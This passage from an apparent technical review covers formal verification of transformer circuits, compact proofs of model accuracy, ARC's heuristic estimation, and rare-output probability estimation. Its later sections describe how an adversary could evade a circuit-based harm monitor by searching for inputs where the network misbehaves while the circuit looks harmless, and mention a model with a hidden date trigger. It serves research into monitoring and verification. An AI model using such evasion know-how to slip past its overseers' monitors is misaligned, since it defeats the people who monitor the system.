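| Agreement | For every x in S, choice(C, x) = ref(x) |
| Invariance | For every x and x′ in S that differ only in irrelevant tokens, choice(C, x) = choice(C, x′) |
| Edge necessity | For every edge e in C, there is an x in S such that choice(C∖e, x) ≠ choice(C, x) |
| Robustness at the final residual | For every x in S, adding any vector η to the circuit's final residual stream leaves the choice unchanged, provided no coordinate of η is larger than ε in absolute value |

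Agreement here means agreement with the reference program. None of the four properties involves the full network, so none is the contract that limits d(x), the gap between circuit and network. Somani treats that contract as a separate condition and adds that a circuit selected only for performing the task correctly may not be faithful to its model.

Invariance follows from agreement because the text inside a string doesn't affect which quotation mark closes it. The reference program therefore returns the same answer for x and x′, and any circuit that matches the program on both must do the same.

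Edge necessity does not guarantee the smallest possible circuit, because it considers one edge at a time. The three-unit network P − Q + R from the previous section would pass the same test, although R alone is enough. Somani therefore does not claim that his circuits are the smallest possible. Whether an edge counts as necessary also depends on his choice of zero ablation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

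### Making a transformer easier to prove things about

A standard transformer contains several operations that are awkward for a solver. Attention turns scores into weights with the softmax function, which uses exponentials. The MLP layers use a smooth curve called GELU. Before each component, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by the standard deviation of its coordinates, which requires a square root to compute.

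Somani replaces the first two with functions made of straight pieces. Sparsemax replaces softmax. For the scores 1, 0.8 and −1, it subtracts 0.4 from each and sets negative results to zero, which gives the weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax would give all three tokens some weight. LeakyReLU replaces GELU. It keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small constant.

Somani trained a transformer with these functions and a new piecewise-linear normaliser. The model had about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. He extracted a three-edge circuit for quote closing and a six-edge circuit for bracket type. For each circuit, the solver proved all four properties over 128 inputs.

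The same approach did not work at the scale of GPT-2 small. The solver still had to deal with the products in attention, and the number of cases grew beyond what it could check. The new normaliser also made the model worse. Its validation loss, where lower is better, was 3.318, compared with 3.134 for an ordinary model that Somani trained in the same way. Sparsemax alone raised the loss only to 3.197.

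Somani later dropped normalisation altogether by extending a method from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). The method replaces the standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over many texts, which makes the rescaling linear. Replacing it everywhere at once ruins the model, so the method changes one normalisation step at a time, with brief training in between. For GPT-2 small, the loss on the training distribution was 0.07 higher than that of a control with the same extra training.

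The largest model shows that a good average can hide severe failures. GPT-2 XL without normalisation was only 0.03 worse on the original kind of text, but on a broader collection its average loss rose from 2.4 to 130. The median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, since a very small number of texts caused the damage, apparently because the model's predictions on them were extremely overconfident.

### Three tests on fresh prompts

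Somani next looked for exact circuits in a model the size of GPT-2 small. A program generated the prompts without using the model's answers. He chose a circuit on development prompts, then scored it on a separate set that he used only once.

Somani went through three versions of this protocol. The bracket circuit got 247 of 256 fresh prompts right in the first version and 255 in the second. Before the third, he changed the selection rule to favor the circuit with the largest worst-case margin instead of the smallest circuit. The worst-case margin is the gap between the two candidates' logits on the prompt where that gap is narrowest. The bracket circuit then got all 512 prompts right, but it contained all 144 attention heads. Somani reports this and does not count the result as a sparse circuit. The quote circuit had only 17 edges but missed one of 512 prompts, so the protocol ended without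 success.

The quote circuit did well by the standards of a probabilistic contract. If the 512 prompts count as independent draws from the generator, its one miss gives 95% confidence that it fails on at most 0.93% of such prompts. Requiring zero misses would also reject many good circuits, since a circuit that fails on 0.2% of prompts has only a 36% chance of passing all 512. But Somani wanted a worst-case contract, which a single miss refutes.

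### Replacing attention heads with programs

He therefore stopped looking for a circuit that was already exact and built one, in the following steps.

1. **Train the model** with sparsemax and LeakyReLU in place of the usual functions.
2. **Remove normalisation** by fine-tuning for 5,000 steps on about 1.3 billion tokens, fixing the scales gradually until step 3,400.
3. **Replace two attention heads with programs.** A program is a short rule that picks which tokens to attend to, based on their identity and position. A rule for quote closing might pick out the mark that opened the string.
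4. **Calibrate the programs.** Somani retrained only the matrices that determine what the two program heads read from the chosen tokens and what they write into the residual stream. He froze every other weight and recorded a digital fingerprint of each, so that anyone can check that it did not change.
5. **Extract the circuit again.** The new one has three edges and includes one of the two program heads.

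Attention heads have been replaced with programs before. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that imitate attention heads in three models. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. This shows that a model can tolerate such replacements, but it is far from exact agreement.

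Somani's earlier experiments on small models explain the freezing in step 4. When he installed programs and let the rest of the network keep training, the network tended to work around them. With an ordinary training objective, a program could end up having no effect on the output. When he penalised the network for succeeding without a particular head, the behaviour sometimes moved to another head. Extracting the circuit again could reveal another path that he had to close.

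Freezing the rest of the network prevents calibration from creating a new route around the programs, although any existing route remains. Switching off the program heads gives the same output before and after calibration, because nothing else in the network has changed.

### A proof in 66.61 seconds

The program heads also remove the hardest part of the solver's problem, which is that a learned head's attention weights depend on products of activations. A rule fixes a program head's weights once the prompt is given, so the verifier can calculate the whole circuit for that prompt in exact fractions and produce a pair of exact logits. The verifier computes each LeakyReLU's input along the way, and the sign of that input determines which of the two linear pieces applies.

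The list S contains all 1,280 development and test prompts from the third protocol. On this list, the three-edge quote circuit provably has all four properties. The verification took 66.61 seconds, with about 16 spent simplifying the network's matrices once and roughly 0.04 on each prompt. The solver took no measurable time because the earlier steps had reduced each question to a comparison of known numbers. As a check, Somani also encoded eight prompts in full, leaving the solver to work out the intermediate values, and got the same answers.

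The robustness result also depends on removing normalisation. Each logit is now a linear function of the final residual vector r, so the gap between the two candidates is u · r plus a constant, where u is the difference between their output weights. If each coordinate of r shifts by at most ε, the gap changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of u's entries. The answer is therefore safe up to the radius

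ρ(x) = |gap on x| / Σ|uᵢ|

If the gap is 0.02 and the entries of u are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the radius is 0.02 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.02. Somani's radius is at least 0.01515 on all 1,280 prompts. The residual stream's coordinates had a typical standard deviation of 0.303 near the output of the full network, so the certificate covers shifts of about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

No such formula was available for the piecewise normaliser. In one small retrained model, half of the inputs for each task lay so close to a switch between two of the normaliser's cases that the verifier could not certify robustness. Somani found no counterexample, however, and the proof succeeded in a matching model without normalisation.

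### Compared with running every prompt

Checking agreement on a finite list of prompts takes only one run per prompt, as Somani acknowledges for his smaller experiments. Here that is 1,280 runs. Checking edge necessity takes at most another 3,840, one per prompt with each of the three edges removed in turn. Checking invariance needs no further runs. All three checks could be done without the solver.

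The proof mainly adds robustness, which covers infinitely many shifts of the final residual vector. Even this result comes from the formula, which is available because of the changes to the network. The radius also leaves some room for the rounding errors of an actual run, which are probably far smaller than 0.015.

The four properties also turn a loose explanation into a claim that a solver can refute. In a separate experiment, Somani fitted short programs to the behaviour of a small quote-tracking circuit. One program matched the circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver searched a larger set of short inputs and found one where the circuit chose a single quote and the program chose a double quote. Checking every input in that set would also have found the mismatch. A solver is necessary only when a set is too large to enumerate or, like the set of shifts, continuous.

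The robustness certificate does not extend to new prompts. Somani's ball surrounds a vector at the end of the circuit, whereas Hadad and colleagues' balls surround input images. The circuit therefore has to be run on a new prompt to find out whether the resulting vector falls inside the ball.

It probably doesn't connect the circuit to the full network either. The components outside the circuit also write into the final residual stream. If they never added more than 0.01515 to any coordinate, the network would have to give the circuit's answer. But the typical size of those coordinates suggests that the rest of the network adds much more than that.

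There is no guarantee outside the list, and Somani preserved a counterexample from there. He also makes no claim about fresh prompts, because he used all 1,280 to choose the programs, calibrate them and extract the circuit. The proved three-edge circuit therefore has less evidence on fresh prompts than the 17-edge circuit that failed. The 17-edge circuit's single miss came on prompts that played no part in its selection, so that test supports a bound on its future failures. A similar bound for the three-edge circuit would require testing it on new prompts from the same generator.

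The certificate also covers the altered network and not GPT-2. This is not a problem for people who use the altered network, though they would have to accept its somewhat worse predictions and repeat the work for each behaviour they care about. If they keep the original network, the altered one is only a model of it, and they still need to show that the model is faithful. Somani suggests, but has not tested, that program heads might also work in ordinary pretrained models with softmax, because the verifier never has to encode the frozen part of the network.

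### The route that remains

Somani also switched off the full network's program heads, which he had made provable. The network still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly (98.1%), so only 24 prompts depended on those heads.

This is compatible with the proof of edge necessity, which shows only that each of the circuit's three edges is necessary for some prompt when everything outside the circuit is ablated. In the full network, other components can do nearly all of the same work. The freezing argument implies that this backup route existed before calibration.

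In his essay, Somani expected a formal search to find a counterexample whenever a mechanism could be bypassed. Checking the four properties could not have found one, because they describe the circuit in isolation. Exposing the bypass requires a claim about the whole network, such as "without these heads, the network never chooses the right quote", and 1,256 prompts are counterexamples to that claim.

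Even an unaltered network can have more than one correct circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits while penalising overlap with those already found. Two of the resulting circuits each chose the right name on every prompt, although they shared only 96 of their combined 2,351 edges. Removing either one left the rest of the network with about 46% accuracy, close to guessing. A researcher who had found only one would have seen it pass this removal test and might have concluded that no other existed.

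Other networks show less redundancy. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after a circuit for whether something is alive was removed from four models, a second search found no strong compact replacement. In Senthil Kumar's retrained models, removing the whole IOI circuit cut accuracy from 99% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison with Somani's result is not exact, because Senthil Kumar used resample ablation, which can add misleading information, and Somani used zero ablation.

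A backup route gives the network a second way to produce a behaviour, which may be welcome to someone who only wants the right quotation mark. But it means that even a correct proof will mislead someone who wants to remove the behaviour by disabling its circuit or monitor it by watching that circuit. For behaviours spread across many components, Somani proposes fine-tuning that moves the behaviour into the program while still controlling what happens when the program is switched off. His small-model experiments suggest that this will be difficult. A more radical option is to avoid training, as in *Spec2Weights* (2026), which deals with certifying networks that a language model writes from a specification.

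## The case for proving an average or accepting an estimate

Researchers who want to keep the network unchanged can aim for something weaker than a worst-case contract. They can prove that the network gives the right answer on at least a stated share of all inputs, or they can give up on proof and estimate how often it fails. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is unconnected with the ARC science questions in the circuit benchmark, funded the main study of such proofs and now works on estimates.

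### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network started from different random weights and had one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

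All the networks work in much the same way. At the last position, the attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 39, the head gives the most attention to 40. It copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their attention, so the network outputs 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head. When the team used zero ablation to remove the effect of order on attention, the average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

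That ablation shows only what happens when an unexplained part of the network takes one particular value. To get a proof, Gross and colleagues use "pessimal ablation", which gives the unexplained parts the values that would harm the network's accuracy most. If the network still correctly outputs the largest number, it must also do so when those parts have their actual values. The share of inputs that pass this test is therefore a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

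The complete proof consists of a short mathematical argument and a long calculation. The argument shows that a certain program, given any network of this design, never returns a number higher than that network's accuracy. The calculation is the record of running the program on one network's weights, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

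The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation of how the network works, but the number of inputs grows by a factor of 64 with each number added to the list.

The team's "cubic" proof checks far fewer cases. In the input 10, 5, 40, 20, for example, the largest number is 40 and the last is 20. The right answer's lead over any wrong answer, multiplied by a positive scaling factor, is a sum with one term for each number in the input. If order doesn't matter, the total for an input containing 10 and 5 is halfway between the totals for the same input with two 10s and with two 5s. If the network is right on both of these simpler inputs, their totals are positive, so the total for the original input is positive too. The program therefore needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There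 are at most 64^3, or about 262,000, of these, and the program uses the least favourable order for each one.

The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid listing even these combinations by handling two numbers at a time and assuming the worst case for the third. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 2^47, about 140 trillion |
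| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25, about 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21, about 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with cheaper bounds on attention scores | 31.6% | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic, with cheaper bounds on attention scores and the direct path | 28.3% | 2^21 |

The last two proofs shorten part of the calculation, but the networks are so small that the total still rounds to the same power of two.

Taking the worst case of several quantities separately can make a bound much looser. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two terms that depend on the largest number. The first is 0 when that number is 40 and 10 when it is 50. The second is 10 for 40 and 0 for 50, give or take 1. The lead is never below 9, but taking the worst case of each term separately gives 0 − 1 = −1, because it assumes 40 in the first term and 50 in the second. Moving the second term's average for each number into the first term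 before taking the worst cases gives the correct bound, 10 − 1 = 9. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9%.

Gross and colleagues also counted the free parameters that remain once the explanation is given. The brute-force proof has 2^30, one for each possible input and output, while the cubic proof has only 2^14 and the shorter proofs have about 2^12 or 2^13. On this measure, a shorter proof requires a better understanding of the network.

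### How small errors compound

The hardest errors to control come from parts of the network that look like noise. The attention scores form a table, the product of four matrices, with one entry for every pair of numbers. Almost all of this table follows a single pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number receiving attention. That pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so someone who first multiplies the matrices together can ignore the rest with little error.

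To avoid that multiplication, the team approximated each of the four matrices by its main pattern and bounded the remainder. The remainders are small, but a proof has to allow for them reinforcing each other at every step. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

If 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.1, but it could be as large as 1. When the right answer leads by 0.5, a total error of 0.1 is harmless, but an error of 1 is enough to change the answer. If a worst-case bound is ten times too large at each of four steps and these factors multiply, the final bound is 10,000 times too large. The team could get a tighter bound by calculating how the errors combine, but that is the long calculation they wanted to avoid.

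Even at a fixed proof length, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention scores came closer to a single pattern. The tightness of a proved bound can therefore measure how well an explanation fits a network. Unlike in a mean faithfulness score, errors in opposite directions can't cancel in it.

A proved accuracy is also a probabilistic contract, with no statistical uncertainty. The cubic result means that the average network fails on at most 4.7% of inputs, if all inputs are equally likely. Random sampling is better for bounding the failure rate, though. A test of 3,000 random inputs would typically find two or three errors, enough to show with 95% confidence that the accuracy is above 99.7%. The proof's bound is much looser at this scale, but it is certain, and the proof also tests the explanation.

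### Proofs for networks with MLPs

None of these networks has an MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies the MLP in networks that learn modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Earlier researchers had worked out the overall algorithm of such networks but treated the MLP as a black box. The paper explains it as a form of numerical integration, in which each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. This leads to a formal bound on the network's error, and the time to compute it grows only linearly with the number of parameters.

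Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single one that has the same effect as performing both. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 inputs. The team found that the neurons' weights are built from small sets of vectors, and that each rearrangement only shuffles the vectors within a set. In a network that followed this pattern exactly, the right answer would have the same lead on every input. They used this to build a proof:

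1. Construct an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Run it once to find the lead of the right answer.
3. For each input, calculate a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised network's.
4. Count the input as proved if the lead is larger than this limit.

The idealised network serves as the circuit here, and step 3 limits how much it can differ from the real network on each input separately. Each proved input therefore has its own small worst-case contract, and the accuracy bound is the share of inputs that have one.

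The team trained 100 networks. The proof gave an accuracy bound of at least 95% for 45 of them and a bound of 0% for about half. In many of the failures, the team found that the network departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons the explanation predicts. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running the network on every input, and the saving should grow with the number of possible rearrangements.

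The failures are informative because less demanding tests had missed similar problems. An earlier explanation of these networks had passed experiments that intervened on their activations, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiments on a network the explanation could not fit. When they turned the explanation into a proof, the bound was 0% for every network. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but an uninformative one is weaker evidence against it. The translation into a proof may have lost something, and the team accepts that the earlier explanation is partly right.

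### Assuming independence by default

In a 2024 post, Jacob Hilton of ARC argues that proofs of this kind won't work for large networks. A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Usually there is no harmful interaction, but it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. Hilton's example is the digits of π. They appear random, so it is natural to guess that a tenth of them are zeros, but mathematicians consider a proof out of reach.

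ARC therefore proposes *heuristic explanations*, which give a best guess by assuming that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. If someone later finds a connection, they revise the guess. A proof needs no such revision, because it already accounts for every possible connection.

Hilton illustrates the difference with a circuit from an image classifier, in which an early neuron that responds to curves feeds a later neuron that also responds to curves. The weights between them suggest that the early neuron activates the later one, but they don't guarantee it, because the later neuron has many other inputs, and an "anti-curve" neuron among them could cancel the signal. To prove that the later neuron will respond, a researcher would have to rule this out for every other input. In a heuristic explanation, the researcher assumes that there is no such neuron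 until someone finds one. Interpretability researchers routinely make the same assumption when they describe a circuit.

ARC also produced a heuristic explanation for the networks that find the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting accuracy estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from any of the short proofs. In the sum of 100 small errors, this is like using the typical total of 0.1 instead of the worst case of 1.

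### Measuring the surprise that remains

Without a proof, researchers need another way to judge an explanation. ARC proposes *surprise accounting*, which adds two quantities measured in bits. A bit is the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss. The first quantity is the surprise of the explanation, meaning how many features of the network must be a certain way for it to hold. The second is how surprising the behaviour remains once the explanation is known. The first corresponds roughly to the length of a proof, and the second to the looseness of its bound.

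Hilton's example is a logical circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its AND, OR and NOT gates look random, yet its output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin toss, or one bit, for a total of 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, and an OR of two random values is true three quarters of the time. Specifying that this gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit, and it reduces the surprise of each output to log2(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits.

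The gates also follow a pattern. The circuit's two halves read the same inputs, and its NOT gates are arranged so that the halves tend to give opposite outputs. The bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and an AND wherever the top half has an OR. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always true and the final OR always gives TRUE.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
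|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The pattern of NOT gates alone hardly lowers the total, but the full pattern cuts it to 23 bits. Hilton built the circuit by making 21 random choices for the top half and copying its negation, so no better explanation should exist unless some other pattern arose by chance. The full explanation is also a proof, though not every heuristic explanation is.

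The count depends on which alternatives someone considers possible. The final gate adds one bit only because Hilton assumes it was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. He acknowledges that this choice is somewhat arbitrary and that ARC has not resolved the problem. A trained network is harder, because nobody has an agreed list of the networks it might have been.

### Trying to beat random sampling

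In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this the matching sampling principle. Sampling with 1/ε² runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some algorithm can match this error in the same time if it also receives a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of the network's weights, and no human needs to be able to understand it.

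The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. It means roughly that the algorithm may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a crude argument predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic algorithm would use 1 for only those 100 inputs, among perhaps trillions, and keep its estimate of 0 for the rest. It would change that estimate to 1 only if it were given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

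Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of samples an estimate needs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18, and a few million samples are enough to estimate it by measuring each condition separately and multiplying the results. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18. But if a single hidden cause triggers all three conditions, the real probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The estimate is therefore reliable only if it accounts for the important connections between the conditions.

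*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that reaches the goal for MLPs with random weights. The algorithm calculates a network's average output over random inputs from its weights, without running the network on any input. This works because each unit in a wide network adds up many small contributions, so its values over all inputs roughly follow a bell curve. For a curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output of a ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and the unit exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. An estimate of the average from 100 random samples would typically be off by 0.06, and the samples would usually include no value above 3.

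The algorithm passes the mean and covariances of each layer's values to the next layer, along with cumulants, further quantities that describe departures from a bell curve. For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the team proved that the algorithm's best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, provided the required accuracy is high enough. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

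The algorithm did especially well on rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, and gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples take. Its relative error was below 30% for events with a probability of around two in a million, for which sampling with the same amount of computation is worse than guessing zero.

These results are for untrained networks, which have no learned structure that could violate the independence assumptions. Circuits exist because training creates such structure. In a 2026 post about ARC's plans, Michael Winer says the organisation hopes to record structure as it forms during training and feed it to an estimator. ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and Winer says continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

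*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also points out that an explanation of limited size has to cover a rare harmful behaviour that contributes nothing to the network's ordinary performance, without spending space on every other irrelevant detail. Choosing a circuit for its mean faithfulness has the same problem, because components that matter on only a few prompts barely affect the score.

### Events too rare to sample

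Estimation for trained language models is most developed for rare outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the probability that a random input leads a model to a particular output when that output is too rare to appear in a sample. The rare event was a certain unlikely token getting the highest logit. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order.

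To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could use only 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model, which is usually too few to see the model output a given token even once.

Importance sampling methods search for inputs that cause the event, then correct for oversampling them. If a method makes certain inputs 10,000 times more likely than normal, and 1% of its samples are such inputs and produce the event, the estimate is 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. The correction makes the estimate right on average, but the search must find some inputs that cause the event.

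The other group works with the model's activations and needs no such inputs. Its main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the vector the model produces just before the logits. It splits each vector in two: a component along a direction that leads to the target token, and the remainder. If the two parts vary independently, any component can go with any remainder, so 65,536 runs provide 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token.

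Both kinds of method beat random sampling, and importance sampling outperformed QLD. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't search for inputs. For example, if a model outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input, finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives that hash a probability of 2^−256. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, adds the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

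Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published a new activation method in July 2026 and tested it on the same models and kinds of text. Their method, GA-AMLS, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Take a population of final activation vectors and fit a probability distribution to them.
2. Score each vector by how far the target token's logit is ahead of or behind the highest other logit.
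3. Set a threshold that some of the vectors pass, discard the rest and replace them with copies of those that passed.
4. Move the copies by small random steps that follow the fitted distribution and never fall below the threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token wins.

The estimate is the product of the fractions of vectors that passed at each stage. If a tenth of the vectors pass at each of seven stages, the estimated probability is 10^−7, although each stage only had to estimate a probability of one in ten.

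Whether GA-AMLS or QLD does better depends on which errors matter more. Wu and Hilton's error measure is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores only 1.4. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, so it does better than GA-AMLS on this measure. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both kinds of error about equally, GA-AMLS did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. For a safety audit, an overestimate is usually the better mistake, so QLD may be more useful despite being less accurate.

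The 2024 error measure is also infinite when an estimate is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu dropped the adjustment and used a measure that stays finite, so their comparison is closer to real use. The true probabilities are still uncertain for the rarest tokens, because an event with probability 10^−9 occurs only about four times in 2^32 runs.

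Neither study looked at circuits, but the same methods could in principle estimate the probability that d(x), the disagreement between circuit and network, exceeds the tolerance, even when that probability is too low to measure by sampling.

Unlike a bound, such an estimate has no guaranteed limit on its error. The zero-failure bound is false at most 5% of the time, for any network. The GA-AMLS estimate is reliable only if the fitted distribution is accurate far out in its tail, where there are no data to check it. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a mismatch there. Across target tokens, the typical spread of the errors ranged from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000. Some activation vectors the method reaches may also correspond to no possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certificates.

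A researcher can test an estimator on events common enough to sample, and should distrust it if it fails there. Passing the test is some evidence for the estimator, but it doesn't show that the estimator is right about an event a thousand times rarer, because the independence assumption or the fitted distribution may be wrong only in the far tail.

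## What changes when an adversary chooses the inputs

A failure rate, whether proved or estimated, applies to inputs drawn at random from a specified distribution. In use, inputs may follow a different distribution, and an adversary may choose some of them to make the circuit mislead. Suppose a company monitors a circuit to predict when its model is about to do something harmful. An adversary can evade the monitor by finding an input on which the network does harm while the circuit's output stays harmless, however rare such inputs are.

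### How far a probabilistic contract stretches

Let D be the distribution that the researcher tested and Q the distribution that the system meets in use. The failing set F has probability at most ε under D. Suppose also that no input is more than k times as likely under Q as under D, so that Q(x) ≤ k·D(x) for every x. Adding up the inputs in F gives

Q(F) = Σ Q(x) ≤ k · Σ D(x) ≤ kε

If no input becomes more than k times as likely as it was in the test, a failure rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 10% when k is 100. Many ordinary changes are milder. If the fifteen IOI templates were equally common in the test and users write only sentences that fit a single template, k is 15 and the limit is 1.5%.

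The condition fails when users write something that the test could never produce, because D(x) is then 0 and no k is large enough. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, a study of when a classifier should decline to answer, measure how far Q exceeds k times the tested distribution:

excess(k) = Σ max(Q(x) − k·D(x), 0)

The excess is 0 when the condition holds. Otherwise, we can add it to the bound to get Q(F) ≤ kε + excess(k). If 2% of the prompts in use have a form that no template generates, and the rest satisfy the condition with k = 100, the failure rate can reach 12%.

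Some evidence suggests that circuits survive natural shifts in the inputs fairly well. Anani and colleagues searched for circuits on ordinary collections of photographs, then searched again on altered collections and compared the two sets of circuits. Certified circuits overlapped more with their originals than uncertified circuits did, except on one collection of anomalous images, where the results for both varied widely. Overlap is indirect evidence about failures, since earlier work reviewed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that two circuits can share many components without being equally faithful.

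An adversary can make the bound useless. Someone who knows a failing input x can send it every time, which gives x probability 1 under Q, so k must be at least 1/D(x). Because x belongs to the failing set, D(x) is at most ε, so kε is at least 1. The bound then allows a failure rate of 100%, which is also the actual rate. If only 1% of the traffic comes from such people, the overall failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the tested 0.1%.

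### The cost of finding one failure

The remaining protection is the difficulty of finding a failing input. Someone who draws inputs at random from D finds one after about 1/ε tries on average, or 1,000 tries when ε is 0.1%. If none of 3,000 test prompts fails, we can therefore be 95% confident that a random attacker will need at least about 1,000 tries on average, but a script can make 1,000 tries in minutes.

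Guided search may find failures in far fewer trials than random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared the two on simulated agents trained by trial and error, one driving a car and the other keeping a humanoid body upright. Random testing took a median of 110,000 episodes to make the humanoid fall. The team then trained a second network to predict failures, using records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fell more often. The team drew many starting positions and ran the agent only from those the second network rated most dangerous, which produced a fall after a median of 33 episodes. For the car, the median number of episodes before a failure dropped from 1,000 to 5.

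The trick depends on weak and strong versions failing in similar ways. Circuits might offer something comparable, because a smaller circuit from the same ranking of edges usually fails more often than a larger one. Circuits also give an attacker a better signal than a fall does, because the disagreement d(x) rises before it crosses the tolerance, and an attacker who has the weights can follow its gradient. There are probably failures for such a search to find. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found very large errors on harmless prompts by random sampling alone, and most of the vision circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by sampling fail on inputs close to the images they came from.

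An adversary's search for failing inputs doesn't always succeed. Parulekar and Liu note that methods that search through text often find no trigger for the rarest outputs of small language models. For the model that outputs a cryptographic hash, such a search has no realistic chance of finding a trigger even if one exists. The failure rate ε therefore determines only how many random samples it takes, on average, to find a failure. Two circuits with the same ε can differ a thousandfold in how hard they are to attack, depending on whether the error grows gradually towards the failing inputs or jumps suddenly when it reaches them.

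To measure d(x), an attacker also needs the network's weights, the circuit and the ablation values. Someone who can only send prompts to a public service has none of these, but they could attack a similar open model and hope that the result carries over.

### Paraphrases that change the explanation

The most direct evidence about language models comes from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested replacement networks rather than circuits obtained by ablation. Researchers train a replacement network to imitate one part of a model in a form that people can read. A sparse autoencoder encodes the residual stream at some layer as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the stream from the list. A transcoder approximates an MLP layer's output from its input. Each position in the list is called a feature, and a language model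 labels it, for example as "mold growth", by summarising the texts that activate it. Many researchers now trace circuits through these features instead of the original components, so their circuits can be no more faithful than the imitation.

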